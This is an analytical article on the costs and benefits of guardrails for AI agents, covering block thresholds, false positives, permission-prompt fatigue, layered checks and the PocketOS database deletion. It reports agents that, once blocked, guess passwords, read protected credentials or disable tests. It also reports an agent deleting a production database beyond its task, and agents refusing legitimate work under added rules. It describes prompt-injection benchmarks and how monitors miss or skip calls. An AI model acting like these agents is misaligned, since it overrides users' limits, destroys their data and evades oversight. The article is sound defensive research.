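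The threshold should also vary with the action. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. If it approves the payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%, but a $50 payment only if the chance is above 23%. A guardrail could use a much lower threshold for deleting rows from a live database than for overwriting a scratch file.

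A guardrail can pay for itself overall even though many of its blocks don't. Suppose *L* is 100 times *c*, so the threshold is about 1%, and the 4,083 blocks in the opening example fall into two groups:

| Group | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Net benefit, in units of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 80 | 920 | 7,080 |
| Lower scores | 3 | 3,080 | −2,780 |
| Both | 83 | 4,000 | 4,300 |

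The guardrail is worth having overall, but the developer would gain by raising the threshold until the lower group passes, even though this would let through three additional dangerous actions.

The rule works only if the score is a real probability, but classifiers are often trained on data in which unwanted actions are much more common than in real use. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that checks each tool call before it runs and was trained on 7,000 examples, half of them unsafe. Suppose a classifier trained on such an even mix gives an action a 90% chance of being harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful in real use, the developer has to divide those odds by 9,999, which leaves a probability of about 0.09%. A score of 99.9% would become about 9%. Elkan proves that this correction is valid if only the base rate differs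 between training and real use. When the scores rank actions well but aren't good probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines, which is an easy mistake to make with guardrails. Without a guardrail, the 100 dangerous actions cause a loss of 100*L*. With it, the 17 misses cause a loss of 17*L*, so the benefit is 83*L* before subtracting the losses from wrong blocks. Counting each prevented harm as a gain of *L* as well would give the guarded agent a net gain of 83*L* − 17*L* = 66*L*. Compared with the unguarded agent's loss of 100*L*, that makes the benefit look like 166*L*, twice its true size.

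### What belongs in the cost of a wrong block

A wrongly blocked action is least disruptive when the agent reads the reason for the block, finds an acceptable alternative and continues. This takes a few seconds and some computing. A person may instead have to look at what happened and approve the action, which interrupts whatever they were doing. If the agent gives up, the user loses the work or does it by hand.

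The rare bad outcomes can dominate the average. Suppose that out of 100 wrong blocks, 80 cost half a minute for a retry, 15 cost a person five minutes, and five lead to an abandoned task that takes an hour to redo. The average is

(80 × 0.5 + 15 × 5 + 5 × 60)/100 = 4.15 minutes.

Abandoned tasks account for 72% of the time lost, although only 5% of wrong blocks lead to one. Helping the agent recover from a block may therefore save more time than modestly reducing the false positive rate. At 4.15 minutes per wrong block, the guardrail in the opening example saves time overall if a prevented harm would have taken up more than about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

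Wrong blocks do more harm than any of these when they lead a user to leave or switch the guardrail off. A developer who loses patience after the tenth wrong block and goes back to running the agent without checks also loses the protection on every later action. The tenth wrong block in a session therefore probably does more harm than the first, and a single average value for *c* will be too low for sessions where errors cluster.

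Checks take time even when the guardrail blocks nothing. Zheng and colleagues measured about 0.6 seconds per check for their model, or 2.5 seconds per task, which was 7% of the total running time. At that rate, a million checks would take 167 hours, compared with 277 hours for 4,000 wrong blocks at 4.15 minutes each. If someone waited through every check, the break-even point would rise from 3 hours and 20 minutes to about 5 hours and 20 minutes. Usually nobody is waiting, so the true figure should be closer to 3 hours and 20 minutes.

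Running the classifier also costs money. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on four subscription plans for auto mode's extra tokens and absorbed the cost itself. It planned to do the same for business customers.

### Why the prevented loss is hard to know

When a guardrail correctly blocks a deletion, there is no damage to measure. The developer has to estimate the damage the deletion would have caused, which depends on what it would have removed, whether a backup existed, and whether the agent would have noticed its mistake.

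A correct block also doesn't always prevent the loss. In the earlier invented example of an agent that deletes files, the agent found another way to delete them after a third of the correct blocks. At the same rate here, the guardrail would prevent only two-thirds of the losses it detects, and the break-even point would rise from 48 wrong blocks to 72.

The biggest difficulty is that a few disasters can make up most of the time a guardrail saves. Suppose 82 of the 83 blocked actions would each have lost the company an hour and the other would have lost it 5,000 hours. The average is then 61 hours, about 18 times the break-even point of 3 hours and 20 minutes. Without that disaster in the sample, the average would be one hour and the same guardrail would look like a waste of time. Most companies will not have seen enough disasters to estimate how often they occur.

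Instead of estimating *L*, a developer can often just judge whether it is plausibly above the break-even point. A loss of more than a few hours of work is plausible when an agent has access to patient records or a live database. It is not plausible for files in a temporary folder, so the guardrail doesn't need to cover them.

### The price of strictness for household robots

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, measured both sides of this trade. An embodied agent controls a body, in this case a simulated robot in a simulated house. The researchers gave it 300 harmless chores and 300 dangerous instructions, such as ones that would start a fire, and disguised the dangerous ones with five methods of attack. They tested six guardrails in twelve configurations. These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model, as the planner:

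| Guardrail | Harmless instructions blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 61.87% | 41.91% |
| Llama Guard 3, reads the instruction | 2.68% | 59.20% | 17.69% |
| EMBGuard, reads the plan | 26.76% | 45.15% | 18.21% |
| RoboSafe, checks each movement | 74.92% | 20.74% | 15.07% |

Task completion falls roughly in proportion to the false positive rate. If every wrong block ended a task that had an average chance of success, EMBGuard's false positive rate of 26.76% would reduce completion from 61.87% to 61.87% × (1 − 0.2676), or 45.3%. The measured value was 45.15%. RoboSafe's completion rate was 20.7%, higher than the 15.5% this formula predicts, probably because RoboSafe can send the robot corrective actions instead of ending the task.

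Stricter guardrails didn't always prevent more harm. EMBGuard blocked ten times as many harmless instructions as Llama Guard, yet slightly more attacks ended in harm with EMBGuard. Of these two configurations, Llama Guard is therefore the better choice on both measures.

RoboSafe prevented more harm than Llama Guard, but the robot completed far fewer chores. Suppose a robot receives 100,000 instructions, of which 1% are attacks. Going by the table, RoboSafe would prevent about 26 more harms than Llama Guard, and the robot would complete about 38,000 fewer chores. Each extra harm prevented would therefore have to matter more than about 1,450 chores, as preventing a house fire might well do. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboSafe had a larger safety advantage (5.8% of attacks ended in harm, against 20.1% with Llama Guard), but it blocked 91% of harmless instructions, and completion fell from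 64.8% to 11.3%.

Wang and colleagues rank the guardrails by a simple average of five measures, which puts Llama Guard first and RoboSafe last with both models. Weighting the measures equally assumes particular values of *c* and *L*, and someone who considers a fire far worse than an unfinished chore could reasonably reverse the ranking.

These false positive rates are per instruction, not per action. A wrong block in this benchmark also usually ends the task, so the results are close to the worst case for how much a wrong block disrupts an agent's work.

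### Which harmless actions guardrails block

Zheng and colleagues examined all 307 false positives that their guardrail produced on five sets of labelled examples, and assigned each one a main cause:

| Main cause | Share of false positives |
|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 43.6% |
| Suspicious content that the agent handled safely | 25.7% |
| Poor-quality work mistaken for a safety risk | 20.8% |
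| Authorised action outside the system | 3.3% |
| Broad but authorised action | 1.6% |
| Other | 4.9% |

In one of StepGuard's test cases, a user asks an agent to publish a trading signal for Tesla shares, but the request also contains an instruction to publish a false claim of fraud. The agent ignores that instruction and publishes only the verified signal. StepGuard judged this case correctly, but a guardrail that reacts to the false claim instead of the agent's action would block a harmless message.

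The list gives another reason to doubt that errors are independent. Someone who works with payment systems or shell commands uses sensitive tools all day and so will repeatedly run into the most common cause of false positives, while someone who drafts documents may never encounter it.

StepGuard's effect on completed tasks also depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Benchmark | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with | Unwanted behaviour, without → with |
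|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 89.7% → 90.7% | 25.1% → 1.2% |
| AgentDyn | 73.3% → 66.7% | 21.2% → 9.3% |
| AgentHarm | 70.9% → 52.8% | 22.8 → 3.4 |

The last column gives the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and a score for malicious actions on AgentHarm. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test prompt injection, where the attacker's goal usually has little to do with the user's task. AgentHarm tests requests for fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and its legitimate tasks probably resemble the malicious ones more closely than in the other two benchmarks. Another guardrail, ShieldAgent, cut the malicious score on AgentHarm to 1.3, lower than StepGuard did, but agents using it completed only 18.7% of legitimate tasks.

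Developers can train a guardrail to wrongly block fewer actions. An earlier version of StepGuard was less accurate on safe actions than on unsafe ones, so Zheng and colleagues changed the training to give more weight to whichever kind the model was currently judging less accurately. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks completed rose from 85.3% to 90.7%. On AgentDyn, it rose from 60.0% to 66.7%. The rate of successful attacks rose by 0.3 percentage points on each. The AgentDyn gain may be only four runs out of 60, since every completion rate reported there is a multiple of one sixtieth. If the AgentDojo result holds up, the change added 18 completed tasks for each extra successful attack, assuming that attacks and ordinary tasks are equally common. Attacks are rarer in real use, so the number of tasks gained per extra successful attack would be higher.

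### Who pays for wrong blocks

The company that runs a guardrail chooses the threshold, but wrong blocks mostly harm its users. If the errors fall on a small group, the overall false positive rate can be low while that group can hardly work. Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 sessions in the earlier example involve security work and receive half of the 4,000 wrong blocks. Security sessions then average 20 wrong blocks each, and the others average about 0.2. The false positive rate is still 0.4% overall, but it is about 20% for security work.

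Security and biology are difficult areas for guardrails because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. A security professional looking for a flaw to repair may send the same request as someone who wants to exploit it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company's safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, although the company expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic.

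A flag can also affect a user's unrelated work. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.6, a high volume of requests that look risky can trigger extra checks on every request from the account, including those unrelated to security or biology. The user then waits longer, or can retry with a faster but less capable model. New activity that looks risky extends the period of extra checks. The errors are therefore not independent, because one batch of flagged requests slows later ones.

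OpenAI may also suspend API access to models with high cyber capabilities. If a customer company gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend one user, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, the whole company may lose access. A wrong suspension can last seven days, so *c* is far larger than for a single blocked request. Under the threshold rule, OpenAI should therefore require much stronger evidence to suspend a user than to block a request, and even stronger evidence to suspend a company.

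### Verified access and appeals

OpenAI's Trusted Access programme lets approved people do security work with fewer interruptions, and a similar route is open to some biologists. Such programmes work by changing the base rate, which is the share of requests that come from attackers. Suppose a request comes from an attacker 1 time in 50 among all users but 1 time in 5,000 among verified professionals, and that preventing one harm is worth 1,000 wrong blocks. The guardrail should then block the request when the chance that it comes from an attacker is above about 0.1%. It should therefore block an unknown user (2%) and allow a verified one (0.02%), but without verification it would have to treat both alike.

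Verification can also increase the damage from a mistake, because anyone who steals a verified account gets its wider access. This may be why the approvals are narrow. Approval for one level, Daybreak Blue, covers only a specific person or service, in a specific workspace or project, using a specific model and product. Daybreak Red requires a separate approval. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a customer also has to list the internet addresses its requests will come from.

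These conditions are a burden on the people the programme is meant to help. They have to apply and wait for a decision, and approval isn't automatic. Security teams with managed workspaces can't extend their access to customers or other outsiders, which may be awkward for consultants. The biology route is for researchers at approved organisations, so independent researchers may be unable to get access. Approved customers are still subject to OpenAI's other safeguards. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version for Codex, it said in *Cyber Safety* that it planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests, because joining the programme wouldn't suit everyone.

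People without verified access can appeal, but this also takes time. OpenAI asks users to contact support if it repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless or authorised request, and to include the exact message, the model, the time and time zone, the request's identifier if there is one, and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. An appeal that takes 15 minutes costs more than three times as much as the average wrong block in the earlier example. Clicking the thumbs-down button is quicker, but it doesn't immediately lift the checks on an account.

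Most people will appeal only when a block is serious or keeps happening. A company that estimates its false positive rate from appeals will miss the many small errors that users put up with, and it won't hear from users who left. Reviewing a random sample of blocked actions gives a better estimate. This is far easier than finding dangerous actions the guardrail missed, because reviewers only have to sample from the few thousand actions it blocked.

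## New failures that a guardrail can cause

Besides wrongly blocking individual actions, a guardrail can cause failures that a review of its blocks wouldn't find, because they happen later in the run or somewhere else. A failure is new if it wouldn't have happened without the guardrail. For example, if a guardrail correctly blocks a deletion and the agent then starts guessing the administrator's password, the guessing is a new failure. A deletion that the guardrail misses isn't a new failure, because it would have happened anyway.

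An abandoned task can also be a new failure. If it was abandoned after a wrong block, the earlier example's average of 4.15 minutes per wrong block already includes it, so a developer shouldn't count it again.

### What agents do after a block

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tracked what happened after AttriGuard, a guardrail against prompt injection, blocked an agent's action. The agent ran repeatedly on 14 tasks, with and without the guardrail. AttriGuard blocked 13 actions that planted text had suggested and the user hadn't authorised, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine actions that the user had authorised, and in all nine runs the agent failed to do what the user wanted. The numbers are very small, but the pattern makes sense because a correct block leaves the authorised action available and a wrong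 block doesn't.

Giving up is a fairly mild result. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied coding agents that couldn't finish their task without outside help, for example because the folder they had to edit was read-only. These were broken environments, not guardrail blocks, but a refused write probably looks much the same to an agent in either case. The researchers marked the step at which each agent had enough evidence to conclude that it was stuck, which came after about 7.5 steps on average. They ran eight models with a limit of 80 steps, with and without a tool for handing the problem to a person:

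| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls after the agent had enough evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that hit the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The unsafe requests included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling the tests that the agent was supposed to pass. The agent made all of them after it had enough evidence to stop. Gemini 3.5 Flash made such requests in 18.0% of runs without the tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 4.1%. These percentages include requests that the system refused, so damage occurred in fewer runs.

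The tool also caused a few unnecessary handovers. In ten runs, nine of them with GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over a problem that would have cleared after two failed calls. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, used the tool in only a fifth of the runs where it was needed.

Developers can prevent endless loops by limiting retries. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik et al., 2026) describes a design in which the agent gets feedback and a fixed number of retries. If it uses them all, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history. A retry limit doesn't stop an agent from switching to a worse action, because each new action counts as a first attempt.

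### AgentGuard's gains and losses

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) counts side effects run by run. AgentGuard gives a coding agent 15 rules derived from 461 records of earlier failures. The rules are instructions in the agent's prompt and don't intercept anything, so AgentGuard isn't a guardrail in the strict sense. Its side effects may still resemble those of a guardrail that gives reasons for flagging an action.

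The test used 100 tasks, each with one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a missing command. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without. The share of runs with unsafe or otherwise abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that succeeded in every respect rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. Three reviewers then judged what the rules had changed in each of the 300 guarded runs:

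| Effect on safety | Harmless work kept | Harmless work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented unsafe behaviour | 100 | 29 |
| No effect | 139 | 25 |
| Introduced unsafe behaviour | 6 | 1 |

Dai and Wang report 129 safety gains (the top row) and 32 adverse effects (25 + 6 + 1), seven of which involved new unsafe behaviour. The 32 exclude 29 runs that lost harmless work but also had a safety gain, because these count as beneficial. Including them, 55 runs lost harmless work, and 61, or about one in five, had some kind of loss.

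The seven cases of new unsafe behaviour are weak evidence that the rules caused it. Agents vary from run to run, and this agent misbehaved in most runs without the rules, so a behaviour seen only with the rules could have appeared by chance. The reviewers could also see which runs had the rules. Abnormal behaviour appeared only with the rules in 3 of the 100 tasks and only without them in 41.

The loss of harmless work is better established. Agents refused or skipped legitimate work in 58 guarded runs and in none of the unguarded runs. Still, the number of runs that completed all their harmless work fell only from 147 to 126, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.199). Many of the affected runs would probably have left something unfinished anyway.

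The ratio of 129 gains to 32 adverse effects wouldn't hold in ordinary work, because every task in the test contained a trap. With fewer traps there would be fewer gains. There would also be fewer adverse effects if they occur mostly when a trap triggers a rule, but the test had no trap-free tasks to show whether they do.

### Blocking compared with corrective feedback

If agents often abandon good work after a refusal, a guardrail could instead explain how to fix the plan. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, a system built to do this. Its guardrail model can let an action proceed, tell the agent to refuse the task, or return written feedback so the agent revises its plan before acting.

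They tested it on ordinary tasks contaminated with an attacker's instructions. The guardrail model started out prone to refusing, and training on examples of feedback made it much more willing to ask for a revision. These are averages over four agents and two types of attack:

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed | Runs that ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
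| TRIAD before training, mostly refuses | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| TRIAD after training, often gives feedback | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

Over 1,000 contaminated tasks, the version that gives feedback would complete about 420 more tasks and let about 49 more attacks succeed. It is the better choice if a successful attack does less harm than failing to complete about 8.5 tasks. That might be true of an agent that drafts documents, but probably not of one that makes bank transfers.

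The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the training changed the guardrail's judgements as well as its usual responses. But it suggests that feedback is riskier because a refusal ends the run, whereas an agent that revises its plan still has the attacker's text in its prompt and could follow it on the next attempt. Long loops were rare. When the guardrail asked for a revision, one more attempt was enough in 93.4% of cases, and 2.5% reached the limit of three.

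### What people do about the prompts

A guardrail that asks for approval also changes how its users behave. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. It says 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a whole programming language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. Almost everyone who wrote a rule had therefore effectively switched the check off if those are shares of all users, or about half had if they are shares of the rule-writers. Besides these rules, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

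Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be easier to judge than single commands, and they come up less often. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of consent prompts, found that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts and that three read them carefully.

Most of this isn't a new failure by the definition above. Somebody who bypasses a guardrail usually has the same protection as if it had never been added. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of the coding tool Cursor who switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. That could also have happened if Cursor had never offered delete protection.

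A guardrail does more harm when it leads users to switch off another one. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that block legitimate commands, after which the software prompts the user to choose whether to run each command outside the sandbox. Repeated prompts lead some users to disable the sandbox entirely, which also removes its protection against commands that never caused a prompt. Adding a check with many false alarms to a working sandbox could therefore leave users less safe.

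Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them. This doesn't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions with automatic approval went without incident.

A guardrail can also turn a tired user's approvals into standing permissions. Some proposed systems learn from a user's past decisions which actions to allow in future, and they would make this mistake if they treated every approval as a preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust.

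The obvious remedy is to show users fewer approval prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. This works only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly.

### Do guardrails make people less careful?

People might also check less because they expect the guardrail to catch mistakes. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The paid testers who blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on probably did so because they were tired of prompts, not because they trusted a guardrail.

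The closest test is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In a simulation, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second saw only the actions a model had flagged, and a third began by writing general rules ("allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action).

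| Group | Average prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| A model screens actions first | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| Writes own rules first | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The second group is the fairest test of the hypothesis, because its members could see that a guardrail had screened the actions but still had to judge all seven excessive ones. Its approval rate was 5.8 percentage points higher than the first group's. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about −3 to +14 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

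The third group's rate was much higher, but its members were asked only about actions for which they had chosen "ask". People who distrusted a kind of action could have ruled it out in advance, and those refusals weren't counted. This can't explain the whole difference. If "never" rules are counted as refusals and "allow" rules as approvals, the group let through 148 of 245 excessive actions (60.4%), still 20 points above the first group. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The study had no real money or messages at stake. It also wasn't fully randomised, because Yan put all the later recruits into the third group.

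Data from real use also complicates the simple version of the hypothesis. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been saving their attention for moments when something looked wrong, and they may also have had harder tasks.

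### When the guardrail itself breaks

A guardrail adds a component that every checked action depends on. The overhead in normal operation can be small. AgentGuard's rules added 2.5% to the average cost of a run and 3.9% to its length, but a guardrail that queries a second model before each action will usually add more.

Outages matter more. If an agent's own service and the guardrail's service each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, an agent that needs both works about 99.8% of the time. The guardrail therefore adds almost nine hours of downtime a year.

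A guardrail can also break without anybody noticing. Ahad and colleagues found that in the version of AttriGuard they tested, some blocks made the software skip its normal check on the next batch of tool calls. Of 168 sensitive calls in guarded runs, 18 ran unchecked. Fifteen of those did what the user had authorised and two did what the attacker wanted. The researchers found the fault by accident during analysis, after the main experiment, and fixed it with a small patch. Anyone who checked only the guardrail's verdicts would have missed the fault, because the unchecked calls had no verdict.

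### Failing open or failing closed

When a check breaks, letting the agent's actions through unchecked (failing open) brings back the original danger until the check works again, while blocking them (failing closed) stops the agent's legitimate work.

The threshold rule for blocking also applies here, except that a broken classifier provides no score, so the developer has to use the base rate. Failing closed is cheaper when the share of unwanted actions is above *c*/(*c* + *L*), where *c* is now the cost of stopping one harmless action during the outage and *L* the loss from one unwanted action. Suppose one action in a thousand is unwanted, and an outage affects 1,000 actions of each of these kinds:

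| | Read-only query | Production deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping a harmless action | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Loss from an unwanted action | 10 minutes | 500 hours |
| Total cost of failing open | 10 minutes | 500 hours |
| Total cost of failing closed | 33 hours | 167 hours |

The query should fail open and the deletion should fail closed. Failing closed is better when the share of unwanted actions is above about 17% for the query, or 1 in 3,000 for the deletion. These numbers are invented, but even large errors in them wouldn't change the result for the query. The deletion is closer to its threshold, and if only one deletion in 10,000 were unwanted, failing open would be better.

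Two things could weaken that conclusion. An attacker who can overload the guardrail can choose to act during the outage, when the usual base rate no longer applies. Also, most deletions can wait, so a developer can often make *c* very small by queueing them until the check works again.

Read-only queries aren't always harmless either. If a query returns patient records to an agent with internet access, the agent could then leak them. The developer could make such queries fail closed, or let them run and make every outgoing message fail closed.

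Instead of allowing or blocking an undecided action, a guardrail can send it to a person. Yan built a prototype that does this when the classifier is unavailable or unsure. In a simulation of "never" rules, sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of forbidden tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that the guardrail needlessly stopped or asked about from 4% to 7%. Some unwanted actions still get through, since people in Yan's study approved between 40% and 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

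The same choice comes up when a guardrail is working but can't determine what a call would do. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail with formally verified rules, fails closed in such cases, which include general shell commands. In a replay of recorded runs, its rules would have stopped at least one call in 76.2% of the harmless runs and 72.6% of the runs with attacks. Missing authorisation was the most common reason, so failing closed accounts for only some of the stopped calls. Still, users have a strong reason to bypass a guardrail that blocks calls in about three-quarters of harmless runs.

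### Layers that miss the same actions

Developers often add a second check to catch what the first one misses. If each check misses 10% of unwanted actions, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The second factor is 10% only if the errors are independent. If the actions that fool the first check are also harder for the second, it can be anything up to 100%:

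| Second check's miss rate on actions the first missed | Actions that get past both |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% (the same actions) | 10% |

This becomes a new failure when a company relies on the 1% figure. Suppose its careful reviewers miss 4% of unwanted actions, and it replaces them with two automatic checks. If the first check misses 10% of unwanted actions and the second misses half of those, 5% get through, more than before.

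Checks that look at the same information tend to make the same errors. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter judged a command by its text rather than by its effect on files. Two such filters from different companies would both pass a harmless-looking build command whose script deletes a folder. A filter and a sandbox that limits which files the script can touch should share fewer errors.

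Even a person and a classifier can miss the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's study, the testers blocked 14.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If their errors were independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The true overlap could be larger or smaller, because many testers may have seen the same few commands.

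One layer can also limit which calls the next one checks. AttriGuard first tests whether the agent would propose the same call if outside text had less influence. Calls that pass go ahead, and a second check reviews the rest. In a separate test by Ahad and colleagues, the second check blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls that reached it, but 57.5% of unauthorised calls had passed the first test and skipped it, compared with 29.2% of authorised ones. AttriGuard therefore blocked only 36% of unauthorised calls overall, so testing the second check alone would have made the system look much safer than it was. It also blocked 47% of authorised calls, though the difference between the two overall rates could be due to chance.

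Adding a second check can increase false positives. If either of two checks can block an action and each wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, together they wrongly block about 0.8% if their errors are independent, but only 0.4% if they make the same mistakes. Checks that make different mistakes also catch more of what the others miss, so the layers that add the most protection may also add the most wrong blocks.

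A developer can measure how much the two checks' errors overlap by running the second check on the unwanted actions that the first one missed. If each check misses 10% of 1,000 labelled unwanted actions, the first check misses 100. If the second check misses about ten of those 100, the errors look independent, but if it misses 60, it adds much less protection than its overall miss rate suggests.

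## When a guardrail is the right intervention

Before adding a guardrail, a developer should consider whether it is the right response to the failure. A deletion in April 2026 is a useful test case because several changes could have prevented it.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database and the backups with a single call to Railway, its cloud provider. Customers lost reservations and new signups, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains that the agent was working in staging, a separate test environment, when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix this with an access token intended for a limited function, but the token carried broad permissions. Railway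 didn't ask for confirmation. It kept the backups on the same storage volume as the data, and the newest remaining restore point was months old.

These details come mostly from the company's founder, Jer Crane, and accounts of the agent's task differ. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources". The agent wrote afterwards that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

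Someone who responds to this incident by adding a guardrail relies on five premises:

1. The failure will recur.
2. A check can recognise it in time.
3. The harm prevented outweighs the side effects.
4. No cheaper change removes the hazard.
5. The company can undo the addition.

### Will the failure recur?

One incident is poor evidence of how often a failure happens. If a company has had one such deletion in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about once in 40 years to once every nine weeks. The company may also switch to a newer model that doesn't make the same mistake.

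*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that, at another company, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. Newer models can therefore still make this kind of mistake, but press reports can't show how often.

A company's own near misses are more informative. If its logs record that agents working in staging used production credentials a dozen times last quarter, the hazard is common, even if they deleted something only once.

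### Recognising it in time

A guardrail designed to prevent one incident may not prevent a different one. A rule against deleting databases would not have stopped the deletion reported in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so a command that seems to clear a small folder can delete the contents of a different one. At PocketOS, a classifier that read only the command might have misidentified the volume's environment, as the agent did.

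A check can detect that a call deletes a storage volume, and pause the call until somebody has confirmed what the volume contains, without having to detect the agent's misunderstanding. Deletions are easy to detect when they have their own named call, and harder when the agent can run any shell command.

A developer can also aim checks at types of failure that occur often, instead of at individual incidents. Naik and colleagues did this in GuardianAgentBench, their set of 580 simulated office tasks. They sorted agents' failures into five types: choosing the wrong tool, giving invalid or missing arguments, skipping a required call, repeating a call uselessly, and making calls in the wrong order. They then built three checks for the most common problems:

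- Argument validation checks that the arguments fit the tool and the context.
- Tool coverage looks for a required call that the agent has skipped.
- Relevance and cost looks for redundant or irrelevant calls.

All three run before each tool call and use the feedback-and-retry design described earlier, with a limit of two retries.

Without the checks, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the 580 tasks. The checks turned 30 of those failures into successes (19.9%) and broke 2 of the 429 successes (0.5%). At these rates, the checks fix more tasks than they break if the agent would otherwise fail more than about 2% of them. Luck probably explains little of the gain, because random variation between runs would have broken about as many tasks as it fixed.

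Even so, four-fifths of the failures remained. Skipped calls, bad arguments and repeated calls made up more than 80% of this agent's classified failures, so the checks targeted the most common problems but often didn't fix them. The study doesn't report results for each check separately, so it's unclear where they fell short.

Seven of the eight researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the agent platforms in the benchmark. The team also used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write the tasks, run the checks and judge the results. The checks may therefore have steered the agent towards results that the model rates highly, although human reviewers agreed with its judgments in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

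### Weighing harm against side effects

A guardrail can easily do more harm than good, because it interrupts work every day while the disasters it is meant to prevent are rare. The threshold derived earlier applies here, and the result depends mostly on how narrow the guardrail is.

If a company has good reason to delete 20 storage volumes a year and confirming each deletion takes five minutes, the confirmations take 100 minutes a year. PocketOS took more than 30 hours to recover after an AI coding agent wiped its production database, according to The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The confirmations are therefore worthwhile if they prevent one such deletion every 18 years, even without counting the harm to customers.

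A prompt before every shell command is much harder to justify. If the company's agents run 50,000 commands a year and each prompt takes five seconds, the prompts take up about 69 hours. They would have to prevent more than two such deletions a year to save time overall, and people would probably stop reading them.

### Cheaper changes

The fourth premise is often the weakest, because many failures have a simpler remedy. These are the main alternatives for the deleted database:

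| Change | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the permission to delete volumes | Any deletion with that token, whatever the cause | Deletions with other tokens, and damage through permitted calls |
| Isolate staging from production | Mix-ups between the two environments | Mistakes by agents that work in production |
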